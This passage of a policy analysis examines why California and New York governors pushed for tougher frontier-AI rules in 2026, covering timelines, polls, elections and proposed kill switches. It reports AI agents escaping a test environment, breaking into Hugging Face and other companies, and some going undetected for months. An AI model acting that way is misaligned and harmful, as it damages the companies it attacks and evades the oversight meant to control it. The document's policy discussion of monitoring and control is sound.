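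There is no evidence that either governor acted because of Illinois. Newsom's order doesn't mention the state.

### Persistence, alarm or elections

The order of events helps to separate the possible causes:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Gounardes introduces bills on outside verification and on minimum standards for safety frameworks |
| July | AI agents break into the systems of Hugging Face; Illinois enacts yearly audits |
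| Early September | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405; an Anthropic researcher resigns with a public warning; AI executives call for a slowdown |
| 18 September | Newsom orders recommendations on tougher rules |
| 21 September | Hochul says New York could investigate a kill switch |
| End of October | Gounardes and Wright introduce RAISE Act 2.0 |
| 3 November | Election day |
| 18 November | California releases its report |

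The sponsors had kept asking for tougher rules. Before the summer's incidents, Gounardes told Newsday that future legislation needed to include some of the provisions negotiators had cut from the RAISE Act. His two bills in May were an attempt to do that. In California, McNerney and Bauer-Kahan had to get their bills through the legislature by the end of August, before the September panic. Their work gave Newsom certified evaluators to build on, and SB 1047 had already included audits and a shutdown capability.

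Patient lobbying by legislators doesn't explain the timing of the governors' requests, however. Hochul made no public move toward tougher frontier rules when Gounardes introduced his bills in May. If lobbying had been the main cause, there is no obvious reason for both governors to have responded in the same four days of September.

In July, a swarm of AI agents escaped from an internal test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine learning models. Kuang reports that over the summer, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and attacked other companies. Anthropic also said it had found and blocked people trying to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues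 quickly agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development, and several other industry leaders endorsed the idea.

Newsom gave these events as his reasons. The order cites attempts to make bioweapons, AI agents that hacked companies "undetected for months" in some cases, and calls from within the industry for stricter regulation. The dates support the view that these were his real reasons, as does his request on incident reporting, which names loss-of-control incidents recently reported by large developers.

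Public alarm may have mattered more than the incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened about two months before Newsom's order, while the resignation and the call for a slowdown came in the weeks before it. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports RAISE Act 2.0, told StateScoop that news coverage of the resignation had made the dangers of advanced AI "almost like a kitchen table discussion" for the first time.

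Polls can only partly test this. Most New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act in 2025, and Hochul weakened it anyway. By March 2026, an NBC poll had found most American voters wary of AI. So the public already agreed with the sponsors, at least in principle, before either governor asked for tougher rules. People seem to have started paying more attention in September, but no published poll appears to have measured this in either state just before and just after the summer.

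The industry's position had changed too, which made tougher rules less risky for a governor to propose. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported on 15 September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. The talks predated the September panic and grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In 2024 Newsom had feared that SB 1047 would chill AI development, but that objection was harder to make after the head of a leading California developer had asked everyone to slow down.

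The companies' plan still differed from what safety groups wanted. On 16 September a coalition that included Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both of which had backed Wiener's bills, wrote to the leaders of the U.S. Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. California's November summary uses very similar words about the state and companies. On this point Newsom's advisers ended up closer to the safety groups than to the companies, though the similar wording doesn't prove that the letter influenced the report.

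Elections explain Hochul's request for tougher rules better than Newsom's. She was under pressure from both sides all year. According to the Associated Press' *In New York, Hochul moves to thread needle between Democratic divides* (2026), in January her Democratic challenger, Antonio Delgado, accused her of "half-measures", while Bruce Blakeman, the Republican county executive seeking her job, complained that businesses were leaving. By September she was already advertising her moratorium on data centers. She made her announcement six weeks before the election, and by 2 November, the day before the vote, she had signed laws restricting children's use of AI chatbots, as BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported.

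Yet the research center, a ban on toys with AI chatbots and the promise about Hochul's State of the State address all came after the election. The campaign may have made her more eager to talk about AI in September, but it can't be the only reason.

Newsom was not on the ballot. If he was thinking about a run for president, being the governor who stood up to AI companies had become more attractive than it was in 2024. But his ambitions were already known in 2024 and 2025, so they can explain the timing only in combination with the summer's events. Leaving office may also have made it easier for him to propose strict rules, since he would not have to deal with the companies' complaints once the rules took effect.

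### Whether Newsom abandoned his own standard of evidence

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for evidence before regulation, and his working group took almost nine months to report. In 2026 he gave his agencies less than two months to say how the state might require some of the things he had rejected. Kuang called this a "change of tune". A harsher criticism is that his demand for evidence was an excuse, which he dropped when public opinion shifted.

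One explanation is that the evidence had changed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, appeared a week before California's recommendations. Its 13 authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of Newsom's first working group. They argue that once hypothetical risks are now documented. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and have gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

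The text republished by GovAI, a research institute, also describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for future policy. On that view, a stricter law in 2027 would follow naturally from SB 53 rather than contradict it.

This answer works best for incident reporting. No one died or was injured in the Hugging Face break-in, so SB 53 may not have required a report of it unless the agents had also deceived their developer in the way the law describes. The original RAISE Act, which covered more near misses, would have been more likely to require one. If SB 53 was meant to supply the evidence for later rules, its definition of an incident was too narrow to do that well. Snyder said that much of what regulators know about AI risks still comes from what companies choose to disclose or from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers.

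There is also a good case for outside evaluation. Snyder says that after the Hugging Face break-in, outside researchers got only limited access to company information and a few days to review it. Evaluators who already worked inside the lab would know more before anything went wrong. Snyder works for a group that campaigns for such rules, but his complaint is about specific, recent events, which is what Newsom asked for in 2024.

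The summer's incidents are weaker evidence for a kill switch. By Newsom's account, some of the hacking went unnoticed for months, and a power to shut down a model is useless until someone notices the model misbehaving. The incidents support better monitoring at least as strongly. Still, Bullock had expected this part of the report to be "kind of silly" and instead found useful ideas in it about how the power should work.

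The cap on self-improvement is the hardest recommendation to reconcile with Newsom's veto. The state's summary calls recursive self-improvement a "potentially dangerous scenario", so the cap would guard against a risk that had not yet caused a disaster. In 2024 Newsom distinguished between demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and this one would have counted as hypothetical. His best defense is that his own working group urged lawmakers in 2025 to plan for risks nobody had yet observed.

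Even if new evidence justifies Newsom's reversal, it doesn't show that his 2024 veto was right. He agreed at the time that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, would have required yearly audits starting in 2026, the year of the break-ins. Nobody knows whether those audits would have prevented anything, but they would have given the state some independent information about the developers by the time the break-ins began.

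### Who will write the next laws

The November recommendations have no force until the legislature acts, and Wiener won't be there to carry them because he is leaving for Congress. According to Wolffe (2026), in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Wolffe pointed to State Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill on "pacing" AI development, and to McNerney, who has proposed state safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

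Newsom also said that he would issue another executive order the following week, telling agencies to begin administrative work so that they could implement the new laws quickly. As of 5 December he had not issued it. The order would be unusual because agencies would be preparing for laws that the legislature had not passed and that another governor would probably have to sign.

Wolffe would have preferred a special session, in which new laws can take effect sooner than usual. But the new legislature takes office on 7 December, so he thought the decision to call one would more likely fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra. AVERI had urged Newsom to call a session himself or use his existing powers. When asked whether his order was an attempt to influence the next administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job.

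In a statement that Newsom's office published, Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and said that California had the first frontier AI safety law but not yet the strongest. He wants the legislature to adopt safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority", starting in January. His list doesn't include the cap on self-improvement, though he left room for further changes "where the evidence says we need to".

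The federal government remains an obstacle in both states. Responding to Hochul's announcement in September, a White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". The federal government would also be more likely to sue over a law that let officials shut down a model or limit a company's computing than over one that mostly requires disclosure.
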